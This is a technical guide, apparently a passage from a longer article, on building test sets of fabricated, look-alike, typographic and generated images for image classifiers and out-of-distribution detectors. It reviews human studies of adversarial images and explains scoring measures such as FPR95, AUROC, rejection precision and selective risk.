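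The best detector in Bitterwolf and colleagues' comparison, Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer, had an average FPR95 of 27.5% across the 64 categories. It accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network often confuses with sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, but none of the California pitcher plants. The researchers chose the categories for variety and difficulty rather than at random, so the average doesn't estimate an error rate in any real setting.

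NINCO and the unit tests can rank detectors very differently. On the same transformer, ViM had an average FPR95 of 32.6% on NINCO, much better than the 51.9% for plain confidence. But ViM also accepted all of the white images and 46% of the grey ones, while plain confidence accepted none of either.

### Toys, statues and drawings

Look-alikes test whether a model can recognise what a picture resembles without mistaking it for the real thing. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld, November 2025) introduced RoLA (Real or Look-alike), a set of about 700 look-alikes and 500 real examples in 16 categories, 12 of them animals. The look-alikes include toys, sculptures and drawings, as well as chance resemblances in random patterns, which are not fabricated.

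For each image, the researchers compared CLIP's similarity to two captions, such as "A photo of a real dog" and "An image of an object that looks like a dog". The best pair of captions classified 81% of the images correctly. Since about 58% of the set is look-alikes, always answering "look-alike" would already get 58%. Other wordings did much worse, and a pair with "A photo of a dog pareidolia" got 59%. (Pareidolia is seeing a familiar shape in a random pattern.)

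CLIP's embeddings contain more information about the difference than these captions bring out. For each category, Cohen and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of real images from that of look-alikes. They averaged the resulting vectors over 15 categories and used that average to sort images in the sixteenth. This got 87.82% right without any caption, though the figure is probably slightly too high because they tried several thresholds and reported the best. Still, a direction learned partly from toy cars and drawn houses helps recognise a toy dog, which suggests CLIP represents "not the real thing" in a similar way across categories.

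As with a crude drawing, the tester has to decide whether to accept "dog" as a correct label for a toy dog. The label should be accepted for an app that sorts a child's picture books, but a camera that counts cattle would overcount if it labelled a plastic cow "cow".

Look-alikes also need matched real images, because toys tend to be shiny and statues grey. Cohen and colleagues varied material, colour, texture, viewpoint and lighting. Their alligator statues, for example, come in several colours and finishes. Background is also worth varying, since a toy horse is more likely than a live one to be on a shelf.

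### Written words in the scene

A model that learned to match pictures with text can mistake a bottle for a cup if the bottle has a sticker with the word "cup" on it, a mistake a person wouldn't make. Such images test whether text outweighs the object itself in the model's classification. Unlike noise, they have a correct label, which here is "bottle".

A classification error can also make a robot act wrongly. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) had a robot find, pick up and deliver an object in simulated homes, where they had placed stickers bearing that object's name. The stickers misled the robot in 40 of 59 episodes (67.8%), and in some cases it picked up and delivered the wrong object.

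The 59 episodes come from a set of 1,199. The robot completed only a small fraction of those tasks even without stickers, so Iranmanesh and Liu kept the episodes in which they could attribute a failure to the sticker. This excludes failures that would have happened anyway, but it also means that 67.8% isn't the rate for all tasks. With only 59 episodes, the 95% range runs from about 55% to 78%. The researchers also added CLIP to the robot for the experiment because they judged that the original object detector would not respond to text.

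Iranmanesh and Liu cite SCAM, a benchmark of handwritten labels on real objects, on which the accuracy of 99 vision-language models fell by an average of 26 percentage points.

Besides adding a word, a sticker covers part of the scene and adds a bright rectangle. The controls are the same picture with a blank sticker and the same picture with an unrelated word on the sticker. If accuracy falls equally for all three versions, the wording isn't the cause.

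### Pictures from image generators

Image generators can draw things that are hard to photograph, such as a bench in a swimming pool. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used Stable Diffusion, an early image generator, to combine 113 object categories with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. A typical prompt was "A backpack made of leather". (This Zhang is not the Zhang of *OpenOOD v1.5*.)

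One version of CLIP labelled between 93.75% and 95.79% of these pictures correctly, depending on the group, compared with 74.64% of ImageNet photographs, so the strange combinations were mostly easy for it. To make a harder test, the team kept only pictures that four networks got wrong, and 4,835 remained after a human check. Another version of CLIP got 21.9% of them right, and a ResNet-101 got 12.64%, although both scored about 68% on ImageNet.

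The team also tried LLaVA, which answers questions about images in words. It had to choose between the right name and one wrong name, and it got 49.65%, about the same as guessing.

Later sets use generators that offer more control. *CNS-Bench* (2025) contains versions of the same scene with more and more snow, or in an increasingly cartoonish style, to show how strong the change must be before a classifier begins to fail. *GenSyn10* (2026) has 60,000 images from three recent generators (FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512), in the same ten categories as CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It is mainly for testing programs that distinguish generated images from real ones.

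Images from recent generators can be too realistic for a test that needs obvious fakes. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of fabricated legal evidence such as receipts and photographs of damage, people identified 93.0% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus as synthetic but only 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro. They also called at least 27.5% of the real images synthetic in every category of evidence, so the 93.0% partly reflects a general tendency to suspect images. A tester can choose an impossible subject, such as a horse made of knitted wool, so that people know the image is artificial however realistic it looks.

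### Three faults in generated sets, with controls

**The generator may not draw what the prompt describes.** If the prompt is for a spider but the picture shows a crab, the test will count the correct label "crab" as an error. Selecting pictures that classifiers fail on makes this worse, because it favors pictures of the wrong object, where good classifiers' correct answers are counted as failures. Having a person check every picture controls for this.

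For ImageNet-D, ten online workers answered two yes-or-no questions about each picture: whether they could recognise the named object, and whether the thing shown could be used as that object. Each batch of up to 20 pictures included four hidden checks on the workers: an easy picture of the object, a picture of something else, and two pictures that appeared twice. Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who failed a check, and report 91.09% agreement. But the questions name the object in advance, so asking workers what the picture shows would be a stricter check.

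Rejecting pictures can leave some categories short, because some objects are harder to generate than others. *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection* (2026) describes a simple solution. An annotator studies real examples, accepts or rejects each generated picture, and has the rejected ones regenerated until every category reaches its quota. Those pictures were for training, but the procedure also suits a test set. The tester should record how many pictures were rejected in each category. If half the spider pictures were rejected, for example, the accepted ones may show unusually typical spiders.

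**A set may contain only the images that some classifier got wrong.** The version of CLIP that scored about 94% on the full ImageNet-D pool was also one of the four networks used to select the final pictures, so its score on those is necessarily zero. Three of the four were versions of CLIP, and related networks tend to fail on the same pictures, so low scores for another version are to be expected.

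As a control, Zhang and colleagues applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs. The CLIP version that had scored 21.9% on ImageNet-D scored only 11.09% on the selected photographs. The low scores on ImageNet-D are therefore evidence that networks fail on many of the same images, but little evidence that generated pictures are difficult in themselves.

A tester who needs hard images should select them with networks outside the comparison, and report accuracy on both the full pool and the selection. The same caution applies to ImageNet-O, because its makers chose images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence.

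**Generated pictures may carry traces of their generator.** A model can respond to these traces even though they are unrelated to what the picture shows. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, compared CLIP's embeddings of human and AI-generated paintings. When Asperti plotted the two directions in which the embeddings varied most, the two groups were largely separate, although the procedure did not use the labels "human" and "AI". The separation appeared with several generators and several versions of CLIP.

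It also survived conversion to grey, heavy shrinking and cropping, so a tester can't rely on such processing to remove it. Changing colour values by at most about 5% of their range moved some generated paintings a long way along the main direction, though people could barely see the change. Asperti studied only paintings, so photographs may behave differently. The images of human paintings are also reproductions of physical objects, so some of the difference could come from the camera or scanner.

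Other signatures are more fragile. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports that programs trained to recognise images from one family of generators tend to fail on images from another, and that processing an image can remove the regularities they learn.

ImageNet-D may have the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small network further on easy generated pictures, its accuracy rose by 19.26 percentage points on ImageNet-D but only 4.61 on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs in unusual settings. The network may have learned to handle odd backgrounds and materials, or part of the gain on ImageNet-D may have come simply from training on Stable Diffusion's pictures.

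The most direct control is to make images of ordinary scenes with the same generator. If a classifier fails on a knitted horse but recognises a plain horse from that generator, the generator's signature alone can't explain the failure. Using several generators also helps. *GenSyn10* holds back a fourth, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, to test whether results carry over to a generator not used in training.

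### A set for a classifier of ten animals

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cat, dog, horse, pig, rhino, elephant, alligator, snake, chameleon and spider. It will run on a camera that counts live animals, and it may decline to give a label. All ten categories are in RoLA, so a tester could look there for some of the look-alikes. The following selection would be reasonable, though its numbers are a judgement about effort and precision, not a standard.

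| Kind | Test images | Right response | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, patterns and flat colours | 2,822 | Decline | 1,000 new photographs of the ten animals |
| Toys, statues and drawings | 300 | Decline | 300 live animals with similar poses and backgrounds |
| Cards with a wrong animal's name | 200 | The animal shown | The same 200 scenes with a blank card, and again with the word "kettle" |
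| Generated animals in impossible materials | 400 | Decline | 400 ordinary animals from the same generators |
| Photographs of unlisted things | 400 | Decline | A person checks each for any of the ten animals |

The 2,822 images consist of 400 each of uniform noise, shuffled pixels, smooth noise, blobs, horizontal stripes, vertical stripes and random flat colours, plus 20 shades of grey, one black image and one white one. There is only one black image because more copies would add nothing. The shuffled pixels should come from photographs of the ten animals, so that the colours are right and only the shapes are missing. The 1,000 new photographs, 100 of each animal, are for setting the threshold and detecting a classifier that declines every image.

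Look-alikes take more work, and a set of 300 has ten toys, ten statues and ten drawings of each animal. That is enough to compare toys with statues, since there are 100 of each, but not to compare animals, which have only 30 images each. Even if the classifier declined all 30 spider look-alikes, its true failure rate on them could be nearly 10%.

For the cards, the tester photographs or edits 20 scenes of each animal. The card has the same size and position in all three versions and never covers the animal's head. The tester reports how many scenes the classifier labels correctly with "kettle" on the card but incorrectly with an animal's name on it.

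Each of four generators makes ten impossible and ten ordinary pictures of each animal. Someone who hasn't seen the prompts writes down what each picture shows, and the tester regenerates any picture whose description doesn't match its prompt. No classifier is used to select the pictures. NINCO is a good source of photographs of things outside the label list, but its makers checked them against ImageNet's labels, so the tester has to check each one against these ten labels.

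The tester should finalize the selection before running the classifier and leave out all 200 pictures from the fourth generator. Those are for retesting the classifier after a fix, when the developers have already seen its results on all the other pictures.

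## Checking what people see in the test images

A tester who calls a picture "unrecognisable" or "obviously artificial" is making a claim about how people see it, which only their answers can confirm. The two claims are separate. A cartoon dog is artificial but recognisable, static is both artificial and unrecognisable, and a real photograph taken through a smeared lens may be unrecognisable without being artificial. A picture must be recognisable for a label to be right, and artificial to belong in this kind of test.

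Nguyen and colleagues called their evolved images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" based on their own judgement, not a test on viewers. The use of CPPNs to draw the images doesn't show whether people can recognize them either, because CPPNs also drew the PicBreeder pictures, and AlexNet's top label for one of those often resembled the name its breeder had given it.

### Guessing the machine's label

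Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested the claim with 48 of the CPPN patterns from 2014. Most of their experiments had 200 participants each, recruited online. In the first experiment, each person saw one pattern at a time above two labels: the one AlexNet had given it and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 patterns. The researchers told people that a machine had labelled the picture and asked them to guess which label it had chosen. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was above chance for 45 of the 48 patterns.

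A random label can be easy to rule out. People may prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for a golden blob only because bagels are that colour. Zhou and Firestone therefore repeated the experiment with AlexNet's second-ranked label as the wrong answer, which for the blob was "pretzel". People still tended to prefer the top-ranked label, though by a smaller margin. Two further experiments showed all 48 labels at once. One group guessed the machine's label and another answered the question "What is this?" In each group, about nine in ten people picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict.

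Another experiment used eight images that look like static. People saw all eight together, with one label and five photographs of that category, and picked the image that matched best. They matched each of the eight images to its label more often than the 12.5% expected by chance.

Zhou and Firestone thought it unlikely that anyone could easily identify these pictures without some idea of the possible labels. They compared the pictures to a cloud that looks like a dog, although nobody thinks it is one. A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot indicate the difference between looking like something and being it.

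### How the labels and images change the result

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these data and ran five experiments. They first objected to how Zhou and Firestone had counted agreement. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person guessing at random will match the machine about once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, plus half of those with exactly one. By that rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the machine.

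In the two experiments with 48 labels, people chose AlexNet's label for an average of 10.12% and 9.96% of the images, against 2.08% by chance. None of the 335 participants matched it on even half of the images. Agreement also varied greatly between images. One pattern simply looks like a chain-link fence, while agreement on 21 of the 48 images was at or below chance. These figures come from the same answers as the earlier ones and don't contradict them, because people can match AlexNet about five times as often as chance would predict and still disagree with it on about nine images in ten.

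Dujmović and colleagues then varied the wrong labels offered alongside the network's label. They took ten of the patterns and offered four labels for each, so chance was 25%. When they drew the three wrong labels at random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When they picked wrong labels for objects that shared some visible feature with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%. For example, the wrong labels for a glowing orange curve that the network had classified as a volcano were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

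The choice of images also mattered. The 2014 work had produced five patterns for each category, and a separate group of 100 people chose the ones that looked most and least like the real object. When the wrong labels were random, people's agreement with the network was well above chance for the most similar patterns and below chance for the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both.

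Dujmović and colleagues got different results for static than Zhou and Firestone did. They made new static images with a gradient method until AlexNet or ResNet-18 gave the target at least 99% confidence. People who had to pick the right one of three options did no better than chance, either overall or on any single image. Both results may be right, because Zhou and Firestone had noticed a small "object", often near the centre, in their evolved static. That is a good reason to test each batch of static on people, even if an earlier batch was meaningless to them.

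### What remains in dispute

Neither side claims that people readily name these patterns, and the data leave little doubt that people given a list of labels do better than chance on many of them. Zhou and Firestone think this suggests that people and networks use some of the same features. Dujmović and colleagues think people are making educated guesses from colour and curvature, which narrow the choice to several categories, whereas the network outputs only one. But red stitching on a white background could be both a feature the network uses and a hint that helps a person guess. Guessing experiments can't show whether people who could recognise such features would use them to categorise things at all, a question raised in the philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020).

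Neither 28.5% nor 74% is the true rate of recognition, because the rate depends on which labels people can choose from. Dujmović and colleagues chose the close-fitting labels to match the picture, so those labels were bound to attract answers. In a later experiment, they used names that people had suggested for the images as a guide. Their comparison with the network still holds, because the network's confidence stayed above 99% with all those labels on its list. A single rate means very little unless the tester also reports the labels offered.

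### Later human studies

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) avoided the forced choice in *Controversial stimuli*. They synthesised images on which two digit classifiers disagreed, with one labelling an image as a 7, for example, and the other as a 3. Thirty people rated how likely it was that each of the ten digits was present, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100%, so people could answer that an image contained no digit, or several. Many images made with pairs of ordinary classifiers looked meaningless to the researchers, even when one of the classifiers had also been trained on pictures that weren't digits.

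In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) moved to ImageNet and to networks trained to resist small changes to an image. They searched an image generator's inputs for 1,008 pictures that two such networks labelled differently, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four networks used in the search matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. People agreed with the majority of other participants on the same picture 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so they weren't just guessing.

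The four networks' average agreement with participants had to be about 50%, because two networks with opposite labels can't both match the same person. One network could still have done much better than the others, but none did. In a fairer comparison, seventeen other networks that had no part in making the pictures agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

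This still doesn't show that people recognised what was in the pictures. They had to choose between two labels and couldn't reject both, and some of the shapes are hard to describe. People may have agreed that a shape was more like a lion than a race car without any of them seeing a lion.

The opposite assumption, that alterations won't mislead people, also needs checking. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that very slight changes to photographs can sway people's choices as well as classifiers'. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), people often misclassify altered versions of the small CIFAR-10 photographs, but researchers still score classifiers against the original labels.

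### A protocol for the human test

Several parts of the following procedure come from *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026), which includes a ready-made task page for such tests.

1. Ask for a name before showing any labels. People type what they see or choose "cannot tell". The tester writes the list of acceptable answers in advance. Samaha, Boutonnet and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of meaningfulness on perception*, accepted misspellings ("lanturn"), synonyms ("camping light" for a lantern) and longer phrases ("a pair of socks"). Three assistants scored the answers independently and then settled their disagreements.

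2. Run the forced choice afterwards, preferably with different people. Use one set of random wrong labels and another that fits the picture, and keep "cannot tell" as an option in both.

3. Ask separately whether the picture is an unaltered photograph. Include real photographs, because some people will call almost anything fake. Confidence is a poor substitute for this comparison. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), people without special preparation had an average confidence of 6.83 when judging real faces and 6.73 when judging generated ones.

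4. Mix in easy real photographs as attention checks, and decide beforehand which failures exclude a person. Reznik and colleagues used five such photographs and also looked for answers in under a second, long runs of the same answer, and inconsistency on 30 repeated pictures. They tuned these rules in a pilot, then applied them unchanged and excluded four of 64 people. Very small photographs need a more lenient rule, since attentive people get some of them wrong.

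5. Add a noise control if the test images are altered photographs. For each one, take the difference from the original in every colour value, square these differences, add them up and take the square root. Then scale random noise to the same total and add it to the original. If people do equally badly on both versions, the size of the change may be enough to explain why they can't recognise the picture. (Cutting off values outside the allowed range shrinks the noise, so the tester should measure again afterwards.) Images built on an empty canvas need a different control, such as the same number of random dots.

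6. Never show one person the same picture at two strengths. Somebody who has seen the clear version will find the object in the degraded one. *Motion Parallax Improves Object Recognition in the Presence of Clutter* describes a simple way to arrange this. Its researchers had 35 objects in seven versions each, and divided the 245 images into seven sets that contained every object once. Ten people saw each set, so the experiment needed 70 people.

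The tester also needs a cutoff. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes an experiment that cropped or blurred photographs until more than half of the people failed to identify the object. Half is a reasonable convention, but the report should also give the recognition rate for each picture. With 20 people per picture, even a picture that nobody names could have a true rate of nearly 15%.

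### One image with two verdicts

Suppose a tester shows three groups of 40 people the orange curve that the network classified as a volcano (the numbers are invented).

| Task | Answers of "volcano" | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Type a name or "cannot tell" | 2 of 40 (5%) | Practically zero |
| Choose "volcano" or "chain-link fence" | 34 of 40 (85%) | 50% |
| Choose "volcano", "lighter", "missile" or "table lamp" | 12 of 40 (30%) | 25% |

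With a cutoff of one half, the curve is unrecognisable by free naming and recognisable by the choice between two labels. The usual correction for guessing doesn't resolve this. It assumes that some people know the answer and that everyone else picks blindly:

share who know = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

For the choice between two labels, this gives (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 70%, but only 5% of people came up with the name. The others could choose without guessing blindly because they saw that the picture had no crossed wires, which ruled out the fence.

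The same thing happens with Zhou and Firestone's real data. The formula corrects their 74% with two labels to about 48% who "know", and their 10.12% with 48 labels to about 8%. Both experiments used the same 48 images, so the formula can't be measuring how many people recognise them.

Testers should judge fooling images by the naming result, because the question is whether people see a volcano. The forced-choice result is still worth reporting as a measure of resemblance. Labels can also help people find an object that is really there. Samaha and colleagues asked people to name 71 black-and-white pictures, each with a real object hidden in a patterned background. They then showed the 30 hardest to new people with a list of 15 names, and recognition improved on the pictures they compared. People may therefore fail to name a trumpet even when the picture contains one. A tester who made the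 picture from a photograph of a trumpet knows the trumpet is there, and should describe it as hard to see rather than absent.

People could also fail at free naming because the name is obscure. Few would type "tailed frog", an ImageNet category, even when shown a clear photograph of one. The tester should include a real photograph of each category and accept broader names such as "frog" where people use them. This is a minor problem for everyday objects. Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, found that people chose correctly among ten labels for 92% of photographs after seeing them for a fifth of a second. Another group, with unlimited time, typed the right name for 94%. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the viewing times differed and eight volunteers had already agreed on a name for every photograph in the naming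 experiment. Still, a drop from 85% to 5% would be hard to explain by people having to type the name.

### Why another model can't replace the viewers

Human tests cost money, but a second network can't reliably replace them in deciding whether a picture is recognisable, because networks can share mistakes that people don't make. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 patterns to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. When the alternative labels fitted the picture, people chose the networks' label less often than they would have by chance. A second network from that group would nearly always have repeated the first one's error.

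A model used in place of people can also miss what they see. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) showed people only the changes that an attack had made to a photograph. People identified the original object far more often than the 5% expected by chance. The researchers couldn't afford human tests for every setting, so they used VGG-16, an older convolutional network, for the rest. It was much less accurate than the people had been.

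Two models standing in for people can also disagree widely. Borji altered small photographs heavily while ensuring that the original network still labelled them correctly. At the strongest alteration, a second network labelled 48.5% of the images correctly and CLIP 24%, while people managed about 8% in a pilot with five participants. Since a stand-in can err in either direction, a tester can't correct its figures by a fixed amount. A model can still save effort by sorting thousands of candidate images first, provided that people also check a random sample of the ones it rejected.

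## Scoring the test

Suppose a tester has 200 fabricated images that nobody could name and 1,000 real photographs of things the classifier has labels for. The tester needs to find out how confident the classifier is in its labels for the fabricated images, and whether a detector in front of it would reject them. Several measures are in common use, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

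### Confidence on the fabricated images

The simplest measure gives the proportion of meaningless images that would get past software that acts on confident labels:

share above t = fabricated images with confidence of at least t / all fabricated images

If the deployed software has a confidence cutoff, t should equal it. Otherwise, the shares of fabricated images above 50%, 90% and 99% confidence are enough, as for searches. The same shares for the real photographs show how many of them a cutoff would reject. If 40% of the fabricated images and 85% of the real ones reach 90% confidence, a cutoff there rejects 60% of the fabricated images and 15% of the real ones.

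Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds any probability above about 0.99999997 to exactly 1, so images with different logits can get the same confidence. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, measured the effect on a vision transformer that sorted small photographs into ten categories. A randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 86% of the time with 32-bit numbers and 95% with 64-bit numbers, using the same network and images. They recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before applying softmax.

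### FPR95

Detectors put their familiarity scores on different scales, so a score of 0.7 from one means nothing beside a score of 0.7 from another. FPR95, the measure in the unit tests for detectors, gets round this by fixing the share of real images accepted. It answers the question of how many fabricated images get through at that setting:

FPR95 = fabricated images accepted / all fabricated images, when real images accepted / all real images = 95%

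If the threshold accepts 950 of the 1,000 real photographs and 60 of the 200 fabricated images, FPR95 is 60/200, or 30%.

A classifier can have a low FPR95 and still be highly confident in its labels for fabricated images. If its confidence is 97% for every fabricated image and 99.9% for nearly every real one, a threshold of 99% separates them and FPR95 is zero. Software that acts on any label with confidence above 90% would still accept every fabricated image.

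Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that papers use the name FPR95 for two different measures, because some call the real images "positive" and others the OOD ones. *Trust The Typical* (2026), which tests harmful text prompts, uses the second convention. Its threshold catches 95% of the harmful prompts, and its FPR95 is the share of safe prompts that the detector wrongly flags. In the image example, the threshold would be raised until the detector rejected 190 of the 200 fabricated images, and FPR95 would be the share of real photographs it also rejected. If it rejected 400 of them, its FPR95 would be 40% instead of 30%. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports a third figure, the share of OOD images caught when the detector wrongly flags 5% of real ones. This equals 100% minus the first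 kind of FPR95, or 70% in this example.

### Which images should set the threshold

The tester should set the threshold on real images that neither the classifier nor the detector was trained on. A detector tends to score the images it was fitted on as more familiar than new ones of the same kind. A threshold that accepts 95% of the fitted images may accept only 90% of new photographs, which doubles the false alarms. Such a threshold also rejects more fabricated images than a correct one would, so the detector looks better than it is.

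The images used to set the threshold can't be used for scoring either. About 95% of them pass because the tester chose the threshold to get that result, so their pass rate doesn't show whether new photographs pass at a different rate. The 950 out of 1,000 in the example is informative only if the tester used a separate group of photographs to set the threshold.

In their main experiments for *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) fitted the scores on 1,000 real images, set the threshold on another 1,000, and used the official test images for neither step. Closely related images should also stay in the same group. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) divided its test data by patient, fitted its combined scores on one half, and evaluated them on the other half and at outside hospitals. For a fixed camera,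 the equivalent is to divide by day or location, because consecutive frames are nearly identical.

Fabricated images used to tune the detector should likewise be kept separate from those used to test it. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to choosing a new threshold for each OOD test set, because a deployed system has one threshold and its inputs aren't known in advance. They recommend choosing one threshold on real images, or on an OOD set not used in the final evaluation, and using it for every test set.

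Lee and Kang (2026) found in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* that holding back some images from each set isn't enough. They fitted detectors on half of an OOD dataset and scored them on the other half, then repeated the test with detectors fitted only on other datasets. On a classifier of small photographs in 100 categories, a linear detector that used the network's features had an AUROC (a measure of ranking, for which 50% is chance) of 94.51% when fitted on the same dataset and 74.70% when fitted on others. A score that needed no OOD images got 80.84%. The linear detector had mostly learned to recognise the particular dataset. Choosing a single constant on a designated validation set did not inflate the results in this way.

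A tester who tunes a detector on striped images should score it on noise, drawings and other kinds of fabricated image, and report the score on stripes separately. If no suitable OOD images are available, the tester can use the method in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), which treats some of the training categories as unfamiliar and tunes the detector on those. These stand-ins are photographs, though, so a detector tuned on them still needs testing on fabricated images.

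### Precision of rejections

Someone who has to deal with the rejected images will want to know how many of them deserved it:

precision of rejections = fabricated images rejected / all images rejected

In the test, the detector rejects 140 fabricated images and 50 real ones, so its precision is 140/190, or 74%. But a sixth of the test images are fabricated, and in ordinary use the proportion is likely to be far smaller. If q is the share of traffic that is fabricated, then at 95% acceptance

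precision = q × (1 − FPR95) / [q × (1 − FPR95) + (1 − q) × 0.05]

If 1% of 10,000 images are fabricated, the detector rejects 495 of the 9,900 real images (5%) and 70 of the 100 fabricated ones. Only 70 of its 565 rejections, or 12.4%, are correct. If one image in 1,000 is fabricated, only 1.4% of the same detector's rejections are correct.

Whether 12.4% is tolerable depends on what happens after a rejection. A person who reviews rejected images would look at about eight for each fabricated one, which may be fine. A production line that stops at each rejection would make 495 unnecessary stops. For half the rejections to be correct with the same mix of images, the detector would have to reject only about 0.7% of real images while still catching 70 of the 100 fabricated ones.

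Accuracy is a poor substitute here. The detector makes 525 wrong decisions in 10,000 (495 real images rejected and 30 fabricated ones accepted), while a program that accepted everything would make only 100. Some papers report a "detection error", which *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines as the lowest error rate at any threshold if real and OOD images are equally common. With that equal mix, the threshold in the example gives an error rate of 17.5%, the average of 5% and 30%, which doesn't apply to traffic with 1% fabricated images.

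*What Information Matters?* (2026) recommends another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, for cases where OOD inputs are rare. The curve plots precision against the share of OOD inputs caught. The area accounts for rarity only at the mix of images in the test set, so a value calculated from 200 fabricated images and 1,000 real ones is a poor guide to performance on traffic with one fabricated image for every 99 real ones. It's simpler to state an assumed share of fabricated images and calculate the precision at that share, preferably for two or three shares because the true one is usually unknown.

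### AUROC, and the failures it can hide

AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of real images accepted against the share of fabricated images accepted, as the threshold moves from one end of the scale to the other. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen real image has a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen fabricated one:

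AUROC = (pairs in which the real image scores higher + half the tied pairs) / all pairs of one real and one fabricated image

The example has 200,000 such pairs. If the real image scores higher in 180,000 of them and none are tied, AUROC is 0.90. A score that carries no information gives an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC therefore measures how well the detector ranks images, without requiring a choice of threshold.

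A detector can rank inputs well and still make many errors at the available thresholds. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a 2017 detector based on adjusted softmax confidence, on a classifier of small photographs in ten categories. ODIN's AUROC was 89.9% against photographs of house numbers. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs also accepted 50.9% of the house numbers. A stricter threshold, chosen on a different OOD set, reduced this to 17.0% but rejected 19.6% of the familiar photographs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest plotting both error rates against the threshold to show how quickly each one rises.

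Pooling different kinds of fabricated image can hide a complete failure on one kind. For example, a test might combine 1,000 noise images that all score below every real image with 20 images from a search that all score above every real image.

| Images | Number | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Searched images | 20 | 0.00 | 100% |
| All together | 1,020 | 0.98 | 2% |

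The pooled AUROC is 1,000/1,020, or about 0.980, because every real image scores above all 1,000 noise images and below all 20 searched ones. Any threshold that accepts even one real photograph also accepts all 20 searched images. Generating another 4,000 noise images would take seconds and raise the pooled AUROC to 0.996. Because the pooled figure depends on how many images of each kind the tester made, results need a separate row for each kind, and the worst row matters most.

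De la Jara and colleagues also argue for comparing detectors across different classification tasks. They tested seven detectors with CLIP on 17 collections, using each in turn as the familiar images. Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one collection, and the best detector varied with the collection and the underlying model. They recommend reporting the result on the worst collection alongside the average, and retesting whenever the familiar images or the model change.

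### Counting wrong labels instead of strange images

FPR95 and AUROC measure whether a detector separates real images from fabricated ones. Jaeger and colleagues argue that if the purpose is to catch a classifier's errors, the evaluation should check whether the label is wrong. Both approaches count accepting an image of static as an error, because every label for it is wrong. But with a recognisable image, such as the crude drawing of a dog, FPR95 can count an accepted correct label as an error. It also counts accepting a real photograph of a dog as correct, even when the classifier has labelled it "cat". A tester can avoid the first problem by reporting recognisable fabricated images in a separate row and scoring them on whether the accepted label is acceptable for the task.

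To count both kinds of error together, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, treat every accepted OOD image as an error, along with every accepted real image that has a wrong label. The error rate among accepted images is called selective risk:

selective risk = (accepted real images with a wrong label + accepted OOD images) / all accepted images

In the traffic of 10,000, the detector accepts 9,405 real images and 30 fabricated ones. If the classifier mislabels 2% of the accepted real images, it makes about 188 errors on them. Each accepted fabricated image also counts as an error, so selective risk is 218/9,435, or 2.3%. If the detector accepted the same real images and all 100 fabricated ones, selective risk would be 3.0%. The combined figure is useful for judging the whole system, but it changes little even when the detector rejects no fabricated inputs.

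Selective risk is measured at one threshold. The usual summary over all thresholds is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which ranks images by score and averages the error rates among the top one, the top two and so on. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) criticises AURC for giving too much weight to errors at the top of the ranking. Among 1,000 images, an error at first place adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error at place 500. The paper's alternative, AUGRC, divides the accepted errors by all images instead of by the accepted ones, which reduces that ratio to about two. Switching to AUGRC substantially changed the rankings of confidence-scoring methods on five of six datasets.

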